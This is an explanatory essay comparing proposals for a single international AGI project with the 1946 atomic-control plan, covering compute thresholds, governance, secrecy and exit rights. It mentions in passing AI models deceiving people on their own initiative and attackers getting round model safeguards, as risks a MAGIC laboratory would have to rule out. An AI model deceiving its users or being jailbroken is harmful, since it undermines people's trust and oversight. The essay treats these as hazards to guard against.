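# Proposals for a single international AGI project or consortium

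## What these proposals ask for, and four questions to put to each

In a single international AGI project, several governments would together build the most advanced artificial intelligence, usually while forbidding or restricting anyone else from building it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. No such project exists, and a handful of private companies, most of them American, do the leading work now. Since 2023, academics, think tanks and people in the AI industry have proposed various designs. Most borrow from the physics laboratory CERN, the 1946 plan for atomic energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the satellite organisation Intelsat.

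### Why anyone wants one

The main worry is that frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, are racing one another. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that each wants, or claims to want, to go slower and spend more on safety, but any developer that does so alone falls behind and loses the profits. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace, but both worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. A project without rivals could choose its own speed. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, add that a system may gain dangerous abilities during training, so inspecting it only afterwards would be too late.

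The second worry is that one country or company wins the race to AGI. AI that improves AI could lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. If that process goes fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of notes from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Everyone outside the winning country or company would then have to live with its decisions. Joint control would give other countries a say in those decisions, but it would carry some of the same risk because it would also create a very powerful body. Finke warns that a successful global project could outgrow any single member state.

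A joint project would also let states share the costs and the returns. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that by 2030 the largest model could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of a million people. Few states could pay for that alone. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the early returns to be scientific results, which cost almost nothing to share with another country.

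Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible option. It gives three reasons for hesitation when the alternative is well-regulated private development: the arrangement would be very unusual, its bureaucracy might make bad decisions, and it might concentrate power.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ enough to matter in a treaty. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) requires AGI to match the most capable humans across essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Ten months later, Forethought's draft treaty also required the AI to be cheaper than the people it replaces. The definition affects a deadline in that draft, because members must agree permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary,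 an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, a role that would give it a good deal of power.

Developers produce a model in a training run, a long computation over a large amount of data. The result is the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so someone who steals the weights gets the product without paying for the training.

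People usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a ban, a licence or an inspection applies. In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. The MAGIC paper suggests banning training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, while Forethought's draft treaty requires permission only above 10²⁷, a threshold a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

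The danger lies in what a model can do, but Belfield explains that governments often learn this only after the model is trained. They can know beforehand how much computation a training run will use, which is the reason for counting it. This count is a proxy for what the model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. Finke concedes that a cap on computing power would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under it.

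The debate involves two kinds of monopoly. In a legal monopoly, the law forbids others to build. In a de facto monopoly, others may build, but nobody else can keep up. A government could get close to a legal monopoly by creating a de facto one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a project under the US government alone, points out that a central project could amount to a ban on outside training runs by taking up the computing resources they need. Forethought would accept either kind of monopoly. A legal monopoly needs policing in every country with enough chips, while a de facto monopoly ends if the project loses its lead.

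### Four jobs for an international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might perform, from safety research to control of the inputs to AI development. Distinguishing four functions is enough for the question of who may build AGI.

A body may build alone. MAGIC is the plain case, with one facility for advanced AI and a worldwide moratorium on everyone else.

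An international body may build AI alongside existing companies, with its own computers and staff. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for Europe, proposes bringing together leading researchers and giving them first-rate resources to build trustworthy AI. Belfield's proposed partnership of the United States, its allies and Western companies would also start alongside existing developers, but one of its later phases is to "fold in remaining projects", which would move it some way towards a monopoly.

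An international body could license and inspect AI development while leaving companies to build the systems. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would write safety standards, check that companies and data centres meet them, and spread access to the technology. National regulators might eventually require companies to get approval before large training runs.

A body may instead own, or at least control, the dangerous inputs, which for AI are chiefly advanced chips. Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, states that fail the agency's checks could not import them. This is more plausible because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers in the world, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the items under the main nuclear export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has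 governments prepare by finding out where AI chips are, tracing smuggling routes and starting to track the chips. Tracking falls well short of ownership. The model for international ownership is the atomic plan of 1946.

One project can do more than one job. Forethought's proposed project would build AGI and also license outsiders to train AI above the threshold, if they accepted oversight to verify that their AI could not meaningfully automate AI research.

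The labels "CERN for AI" and "IAEA for AI" do little to distinguish these designs, because different proposals use them for different things. In *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti responds to calls for "a 'CERN' or 'IAEA for AI'" by proposing MAGIC, which would be the only legal builder of advanced AI. A piece published by the Future of Life Institute (2024) proposes two bodies, a "CERN" that holds all frontier training runs in one facility and an "IAEA" that carries out inspections and enforces the rules by limiting chip imports. "IAEA for AI" has therefore meant a builder, an inspector, and an inspector that can also restrict inputs. The meaning of "CERN for AI" varies even more. For Chatham House, the London think tank, it is a safety-research institute that would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for access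 to them. For CFG, it is a body that builds AI systems. In September 2026, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos used the name in a call for scientists to organise their own response to AI (*A CERN for AI-assisted science?*).

Some people who use the term "CERN for AI" have noticed that it is applied to different kinds of project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage sets out a vision for a "CERN for AI" but wonders whether to keep using the phrase, because projects under that name may either consolidate AI development or complement what already exists. In Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, two board members of a European confederation of AI laboratories object that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the CERN for AI that researchers have wanted for nearly ten years.

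The real CERN is an awkward model for a monopoly. European governments founded it in 1954 to share the cost of machines that no one country could afford, and it doesn't forbid anyone else from building a particle accelerator. Whatever monopoly it has comes from the price of the equipment, whereas MAGIC needs a global ban. Belfield also argues that rival powers would find it much harder to share an AI laboratory, because frontier AI has significant military uses and particle physics does not.

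### James C. Scott on planning disasters

Giving one body the sole right to build a technology that could remake the economy is a very large plan, and *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the American political scientist James C. Scott, is a well-known study of how large plans go wrong. Scott looked at state schemes that were meant to improve human life but ended up damaging it. He argued that the worst of them combined four conditions. First, the state had made society legible, reducing a complicated reality to maps, registers and standard units that officials could count and steer. Second, its planners held to high modernism, Scott's name for confidence that experts can redesign society from above by a rational plan. Third, an authoritarian government was willing and able to force the plan through. Fourth, civil society was too weak to resist.

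One of Scott's cases is Tanzania, where the government moved at least five million rural people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Officials preferred sites along roads, where the state could more easily provide schools and clinics and also give orders, and they wanted crops planted in tidy blocks. The farmers knew which crops each soil could support and when to move to fresh ground, but nobody had asked them, and much of what they knew was of no use in the new places. Food production fell, and the country had to import food on a large scale. Part of Scott's point is that the government believed it was doing good.

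Scott thought the disasters came from all four conditions together, and that planning doesn't always end this way. States that count and map their people also vaccinate them. His argument isn't a default case for private companies either, since he thought large-scale capitalism was just as capable of erasing local variety. The comparison with AI is also limited, because Tanzanian officials broke up a way of farming that worked, and it is much less clear that a race between AI companies is worth protecting.

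### The four questions

With that caution, Scott's conditions suggest three tests for any of the AI proposals, and Scott's advice to planners suggests a fourth.

Who would hold authority? That depends partly on the voting rules. At CERN each member state has one vote. Other bodies weight votes, for example by how much money each member has put in, and some require a supermajority, a share well above half, for the most important decisions. Authority also depends on physical facts, such as whose territory the data centres are on and who can switch them off.

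How much must the planners get right in advance? A compute threshold is an example of what Scott called legibility, because it uses one easily counted number to stand for a danger nobody can yet measure well. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals all depend on tools that do not yet exist at the quality governments would need, including chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a developer kept to the rules. Belfield assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models and says that the whole scheme loses much of its point otherwise. Forethought expects many of its own specifics to be wrong and offers its treaty as an interim one, which makes it different from a fixed blueprint that grants the same powers.

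Who is shut out? A ban on outside training runs shuts out other developers, while a narrow membership denies a say to people who must live with the results. Exclusion also means losing knowledge, as it did in Tanzania. Chatham House reports a worry that a separate international institute would draw safety researchers away from the commercial laboratories, where they can watch risks develop. That worry is about a modest research body, whereas a monopoly would remove the other laboratories altogether.

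Scott advised planners to take small steps, prefer reversible ones, and expect surprises. The last question is therefore what pluralistic checks and exit options the design contains. A pluralistic check is a power, held by someone outside the project's management, to block, inspect, correct or compete with the project. An exit option is a usable way to stop taking part, to build elsewhere or to end the arrangement, and a treaty can easily provide one of these without the others.

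- A member leaves. Several arms-control treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause.
- Outsiders may build. Intelsat's permanent agreements, in force from 1973, included a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, and the organisation later faced competitors.
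- The arrangement expires. For a treaty that caps computing power, Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the cap. If members cannot agree on them, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

The right to leave may be worth little by itself. Under Forethought's draft, any country outside the project that trains very large models without permission loses all AI-related trade, including a country that left to build its own AGI. But any workable right to leave also weakens the project. If outsiders may build AGI, the race can start again, and if members can leave at short notice, each has reason to prepare for the others leaving. Finke includes a withdrawal clause, with four months' notice, mainly because some state outside the treaty might have a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Finke would omit the clause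 if there were no such state.

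## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under one international owner

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a position to take there. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the problem to five consultants, who finished in about seven weeks. David Lilienthal, who had run a public power authority, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and one executive each from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that a single international body own or run every step that could lead to a bomb. It is the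 closest precedent for a single international AGI project, because the United States then offered, with conditions, to give up its monopoly on the bomb.

### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants abandoned their initial plan, under which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. A uranium mine or a plutonium reactor operates in much the same way whether its owner wants electricity or weapons, so inspectors would have had to work out what a lawful plant was for.

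Inspection would take a great many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates out the explosive form of uranium. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that able scientists would want the job. An inspectorate that did no research of its own would soon fall behind the people it was watching, and it could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle its inspectors had never heard of.

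The consultants' main objection was that rivalry between countries would make any inspection system fail. If countries owned plants that they could turn to bomb-making, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat too.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that only an international body be allowed to mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever the uranium was for. The report called such a mine a "red light". It is much easier to notice an operation that shouldn't exist than to prove that someone is misusing a lawful one. This is the best argument in the report, and it applies to any AI proposal that bans large training runs outside the project. But it only works if there is something definite to look for. In 1946 that was uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction.

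### What the authority would own

The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines and refineries, and the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, because it would need to know more than any potential violator to recognise a new danger.

The consultants wanted the Authority's monopoly to be as narrow as security allowed, so countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually build power stations with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants and that the other half could be open to competition.

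The licensed half depended on "denaturing", which meant adding something to the fuel that made it useless for bombs until it was removed. This looked doubtful within weeks. An April press release in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) describes a meeting of Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing gave. In June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN commission, said in a speech that the public seemed to have overestimated it (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI and other technologies, states that denaturing of the kind the plan assumed is not technically possible.

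The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and they wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. They also asked how the Authority could take back an activity it had licensed and later found to be dangerous, but they left that question open.

### Spreading the plants among countries

A country might seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend them, and expected any UN guard to be "little more than a token". They proposed that the charter spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that none held a decisive share. If one country seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know, and other countries could take over the plants on theirs.

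This check doesn't rely on a vote, a court or the Authority's own managers, and the consultants meant it to work even if the United Nations collapsed. But it mainly protects countries that have plants, since a country without one would get little more than a warning.

The spread would also bring every host country closer to a bomb. Baruch told the UN that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build one, while a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. If the arrangement broke down, the arms race would resume with more countries in it.

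The balance would also have come late. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that if the plan broke down at any point in the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position because its plants would still be there. That advantage gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the plan.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the idea of an international authority but made three important changes.

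The biggest difference concerned punishment. The consultants had relied mainly on early warning, which would give other countries time to respond. A Los Alamos National Laboratory article on the plan's history describes their approach as one of transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block penalties in the Security Council.

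Baruch also loosened the ownership requirement. The authority he proposed would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and its control over mines would vary with local conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as a shift of mining and refining towards private industry.

The third change was that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Meanwhile, one of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead with the plan.

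Wallace was right about the effect, but the problem predated Baruch's version. The consultants had also put raw materials first, and Acheson's committee had insisted that the United States alone would decide when to stop making bombs. The offer was therefore not entirely fair even before Baruch turned what had been an option for the United States into a condition.

The fight over the veto may have been unnecessary. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, by war if need be, whatever the Security Council's rules were. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto over punishments was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

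### The Soviet answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that put the steps in the opposite order. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, his treaty would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance, and the veto would remain.

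The United States would have had to disarm before any tested system of control existed, which it was never going to accept. Historians believe Moscow knew this. In July, Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to individual nations alone, and said the Security Council could also impose sanctions. He also said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a news report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past.

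On 30 December 1946, ten countries on the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on Baruch's principles. None opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called this a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement.

The Soviet Union had other objections besides the loss of the veto. In February 1947, Gromyko told the Security Council that the plan served one country's monopoly (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He objected to an authority that could own and manage plants, and insisted that the ban on weapons come first, though he accepted that an inspection body could take routine decisions by majority. In March he went further. According to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he said that unlimited international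 control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, and that the Soviet Union could not let a control authority interfere with a state's economic life. Restoring the veto would not have answered this objection, because it was to the central idea of the March 1946 report.

The commission could only make recommendations, and the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan in 1948, but a delegate complained in a later Assembly debate that the Soviet Union kept bringing back its 1946 proposals. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

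### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed. He was committed to building a bomb from August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the project. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* are consistent with this. They show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully without necessarily thinking that an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, however, that there is less evidence on the Soviet side than on the American side.

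Other historians attribute the plan's failure more to Washington. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start.

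The American effort was also muddled. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. Truman soon regretted appointing him. Many of the scientists who might have improved the proposal spent 1946 campaigning over whether civilians or soldiers would run America's own atomic programme.

The explanation that matters most for AI lies in the plan itself rather than in any of these people. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. And since the plan had to come into force in stages, one side had to give something up first. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin died in 1945 or the two powers had equal forces.

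### The plan against the four questions

The consultants were vague about who would hold authority. They proposed a UN agency with an international staff, perhaps under the Security Council, which would oversee it roughly as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. They left the voting rules to negotiation, which was a large gap because the United States and its allies dominated the UN at the time. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in reality be American.

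The planners had to get a lot right in advance about physics and geology. Their survey of the world's uranium is a good example of what Scott called legibility. They also made mistakes, such as thinking that people might never learn to release energy on Earth by fusing light atoms, as the sun does. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. That mistake might have done little harm, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would also have controlled hydrogen bombs. The consultants showed little of the confidence that Scott criticised, and called their report "a place to begin".

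The plan would have barred every government and company, eventually including American ones, from the dangerous work. It would have placed fairly few limits on other work. The consultants wanted outside experts to take part even in the dangerous work, so that knowledge would not be concentrated in one organisation.

The main check was the spread of plants, but the plan also limited the inspectors. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it would have had to make its case to an outside body such as the International Court. The plan was much weaker on exits, since neither the consultants nor Baruch proposed a right to withdraw. A country that left and built its own plants would have committed a violation, and under Baruch's version it would have faced punishment that no country could veto.

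### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful lesson is that a radical proposal can become official policy if a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. They also warn that support can be shallow and negotiation risky. Baruch and his team backed international control only as long as the United States made no substantial concession. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could save a capable country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme.

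They also warn that violent solutions can gain support. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Anyone who proposes a worldwide monopoly on AI has to say what happens to a powerful country that refuses to join, and some people will propose using force, as Eliot did.

Zaidi and Dafoe themselves list many objections to the analogy:

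- Governments controlled atomic technology in its early decades, while private companies develop most AI.
- Atomic energy had little proven economic value in 1946, whereas businesses all over the world already use AI.
- Nuclear activity is easier to verify, and governments can control its supply chain with less disruption to industry.
- The world had seen Hiroshima. The dangers of AI may not produce such a plain example before governments have to act.
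- Nuclear weapons add little further strategic value once a country is sure it can retaliate. AI has no obvious plateau of this kind.

Most of these differences make a single owner harder to achieve for AI than it was for atomic energy. The exception is that Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, thought the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than in 1946. They also stress that the 1946 plan is a single case, and that a different shock might have produced a different result.

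The 1946 plan's two cleverest safeguards, the "red light" and the geographic spread of plants, would also work poorly for AI. The "red light" depended on nobody outside the Authority having an innocent reason to mine uranium. Advanced chips, the nearest equivalent, have countless innocent uses, so an AI authority would have to judge how much computing someone was doing and what for. That brings back much of the inspection problem that the consultants were trying to escape. Geographic spread would have given warning because a government can't seize a uranium plant in secret. Model weights can be copied while the originals stay where they are, so spreading data centres among members might provide no warning, even though it would give several countries the means to run the AI.

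Some writers take the plan's failure as a reason to pursue more modest forms of AI governance. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, presents the failure in *Cold War to Code War* as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity, and points to the superpowers' later arms-control talks as a more successful model. Both are probably right about what governments will sign. But partial measures came after much of the damage was done. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

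The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had nuclear weapons. The agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but states and companies own the mines, enrichment plants and reactors. The five consultants had started with a similar arrangement in 1946 and rejected it.

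## MAGIC: one laboratory with a worldwide monopoly

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the modern proposal closest to the 1946 plan. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed it in October 2023, a few weeks before the first international summit on AI safety. One laboratory would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, and every country that signed would share in what it produced. Hausenloy and colleagues don't settle on a definition of AGI, and note that some people use the term for superintelligence and others for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The ban on other developers doesn't depend on a definition, because it covers any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the resulting model can do.

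### How the ban would work

Governments would first enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers. Each member would order the companies in its territory to stop customers from exceeding the limit, and members would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that domestic enforcement would need no new monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons.

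This would be quick to set up, but it would work best when the developer and the cloud company are different firms. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so it would have to stop itself.

In the longer run, members would keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that had not signed or had broken the rules. In 2023 most companies could buy Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, and apart from some American export controls nobody tracked where the chips went. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper for the same summit, adds two inducements to join, technical help from MAGIC for members and sanctions on countries that stay out.

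The proposal targets computing power because chips are physical objects that governments can find and count. Developers may change their data and algorithms, but they will always need computation. The consultants of 1946 made the same argument about uranium, and Miotti drew that comparison in TIME a month before the MAGIC paper appeared.

Companies could still carry out training runs below the ban's threshold, but the larger of these would be supervised. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts this supervised range at 10²¹ FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. *Taking control* would require companies in this range to show that their models are safe. They might have to show, for instance, that getting round a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000, or that the model could not deceive people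 on its own initiative. But Miotti admits that experts do not know how to produce such evidence. If regulators insisted on it anyway, the ban would in effect begin at 10²¹ FLOP and affect far more than a few frontier companies.

The draft treaty has two other problems of detail. It prohibits possessing and using models above the 10²⁴ limit as well as building them, so members would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers do much of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so a developer could argue that most of a large run did not count. A later draft could fix both problems, and would need to, because the scheme relies on this one limit.

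### What the laboratory would build

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to build AI as safely as possible, even if that is much slower. Developers now train very large networks and find out afterwards what they can do. MAGIC would instead start by trying to reproduce the abilities of models at about the level of GPT-4 in designs that people can understand and whose limits they can predict. After proving such a model safe, it would move on to a slightly more capable one. If it could not prove safety, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

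Hausenloy and colleagues mention two possible designs for a safe human-level system. Cognitive Emulation would imitate the way people reason, in the hope of making the system's limits predictable. The Open Agency model would separate the part of an AI that represents the world from the parts that plan and act. They concede that there is little evidence for such designs so far. Their most general reason for thinking a safe human-level system is possible is that humans are an example of one.

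These designs are also why the laboratory needs a monopoly. A safer system would lose to an ordinary one trained with more computing power, and customers would buy the ordinary one. The paper borrows the term "safety tax" for this handicap. If nobody else may build competing systems, MAGIC can accept the handicap without losing customers.

Cognitive Emulation was the research programme of Conjecture, the company where Miotti worked at the time. Researchers can properly recommend their own approach, but this shows a risk in the plan. MAGIC's founders would choose a research direction for the only laboratory in the world allowed to pursue one, so no other laboratory could show whether they had chosen badly.

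The research itself could also be dangerous. One way to make AI safer is to get the same ability from a smaller network, but anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing networks and produce a much more powerful AI. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

### Secrecy and membership

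The site would not be connected to the internet, and staff would work in separate teams that knew little about one another's projects. MAGIC would run background checks and monitor employees' private lives. Anyone who leaked classified work could go to prison, and former employees could not take similar jobs elsewhere.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from the public from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was giving the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb by 1945. The Soviet Union still needed four years to build its own bomb, whereas a thief with enough chips could use stolen model weights immediately.

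The suggested location is a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. But a single site would lack the main safeguard of the 1946 plan, which was to spread plants among countries. A small host might also struggle to protect the laboratory from a large power.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups and approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a single centralised one. They also see no need to move every researcher to one place. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would make security and control harder.

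The option of independent laboratories deserves more than the one sentence it gets in the proposal. These laboratories could test one another's claims that a model was safe, which is the closest the proposal comes to a pluralistic check. But they would need to see one another's work, and that would require relaxing the compartmentalization.

Security also conflicts with inclusion. Any country could join, and the United States and China might lead the effort together, but each additional nationality on the staff gives another government a possible source inside the laboratory. The paper therefore proposes that many countries take part in the ban but that participation in the research be much narrower. MAGIC would screen researchers for security risks and conflicts of interest, select them for expertise, and balance nationalities as far as possible.

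Most members would therefore give up the right to build frontier AI while seeing little of what happens inside MAGIC. In return, they would get a share of the benefits, beginning with new medicines and other discoveries. Later, MAGIC's systems might do much of the work that people are now paid for, and members would have to divide the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues say only that the division should be equitable.

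### Who would make the decisions

The paper does not include voting rules, propose a court or explain how a member could leave. It also does not specify who would appoint the director, how much each country would pay or who would decide that a model had been proved safe, which may be the most important decision. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility and the laws that a ban would need. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national bans and then turn them into a treaty.

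A short vision paper can reasonably leave out some of these details, but the 1946 talks broke down over questions like these. A country can't judge whether to accept MAGIC until it knows how many votes it would have.

*Taking control* describes MAGIC's authority in more detail and makes it extensive. MAGIC would set and revise the compute limits, and certify the national regulators that supervise companies working below the banned level of compute. It would also maintain an emergency system for halting training runs and withdrawing models from use, which governments would practise using. In one suggested drill, officials would arrange with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

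The organisation that built the most powerful AI would therefore also decide how much everyone else could build. MAGIC would lose nothing by setting a stricter limit on outsiders, and might make its own position more secure. Many specialists would want to divide the power to set such limits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports that 166 experts generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set the thresholds for advanced AI, but were divided on what role, if any, training compute should play in them.

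Miotti's draft treaty fills some of the gaps. It would enter into force once two countries had ratified it. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. They would settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, so no court would have automatic authority. A member could leave on six months' notice under an "extraordinary events" clause like those in several arms-control treaties. The draft still has no voting rule. The annual meeting would review the limits and a future agency would adjust them, but the draft doesn't settle which would prevail if they disagreed.

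The treaty also protects whistleblowers who report dangerous AI work to their government or to a trusted international body. That is a real check on companies, but the secrecy rules and the threat of prison would make it much less useful to a MAGIC employee who thought MAGIC itself was being reckless.

### How a fixed threshold ages

As algorithms improve, a fixed limit weakens every year, and a short calculation shows how quickly. Suppose that a given result needs only a third as much computing power each year. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would take

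10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ = 10²⁴ ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

after five years. A developer could then build the model that the ban was meant to prevent while using less than half a per cent of the permitted amount.

*Article II*, the definitions section of a draft treaty against superintelligence, rates one H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second. In practice, a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, a thousand H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and eight H100s, which fit in a single server, would take about 15 days to perform 4 × 10²¹.

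The assumed rate is close to one of the best-known estimates, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and other researchers, cited in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). They estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

| Time for the requirement to halve | FLOP needed after five years | Roughly equivalent to |
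|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5 × 10²² | 50 H100s for a month |
| 8 months | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 8 H100s for 20 days |
| 5 months | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 H100 for a week |

The range is wide, but even the slowest rate puts the job within reach of a modest company. These figures exclude improvements that developers make after training, such as better prompting or letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A limit on training runs does not count this extra computation.

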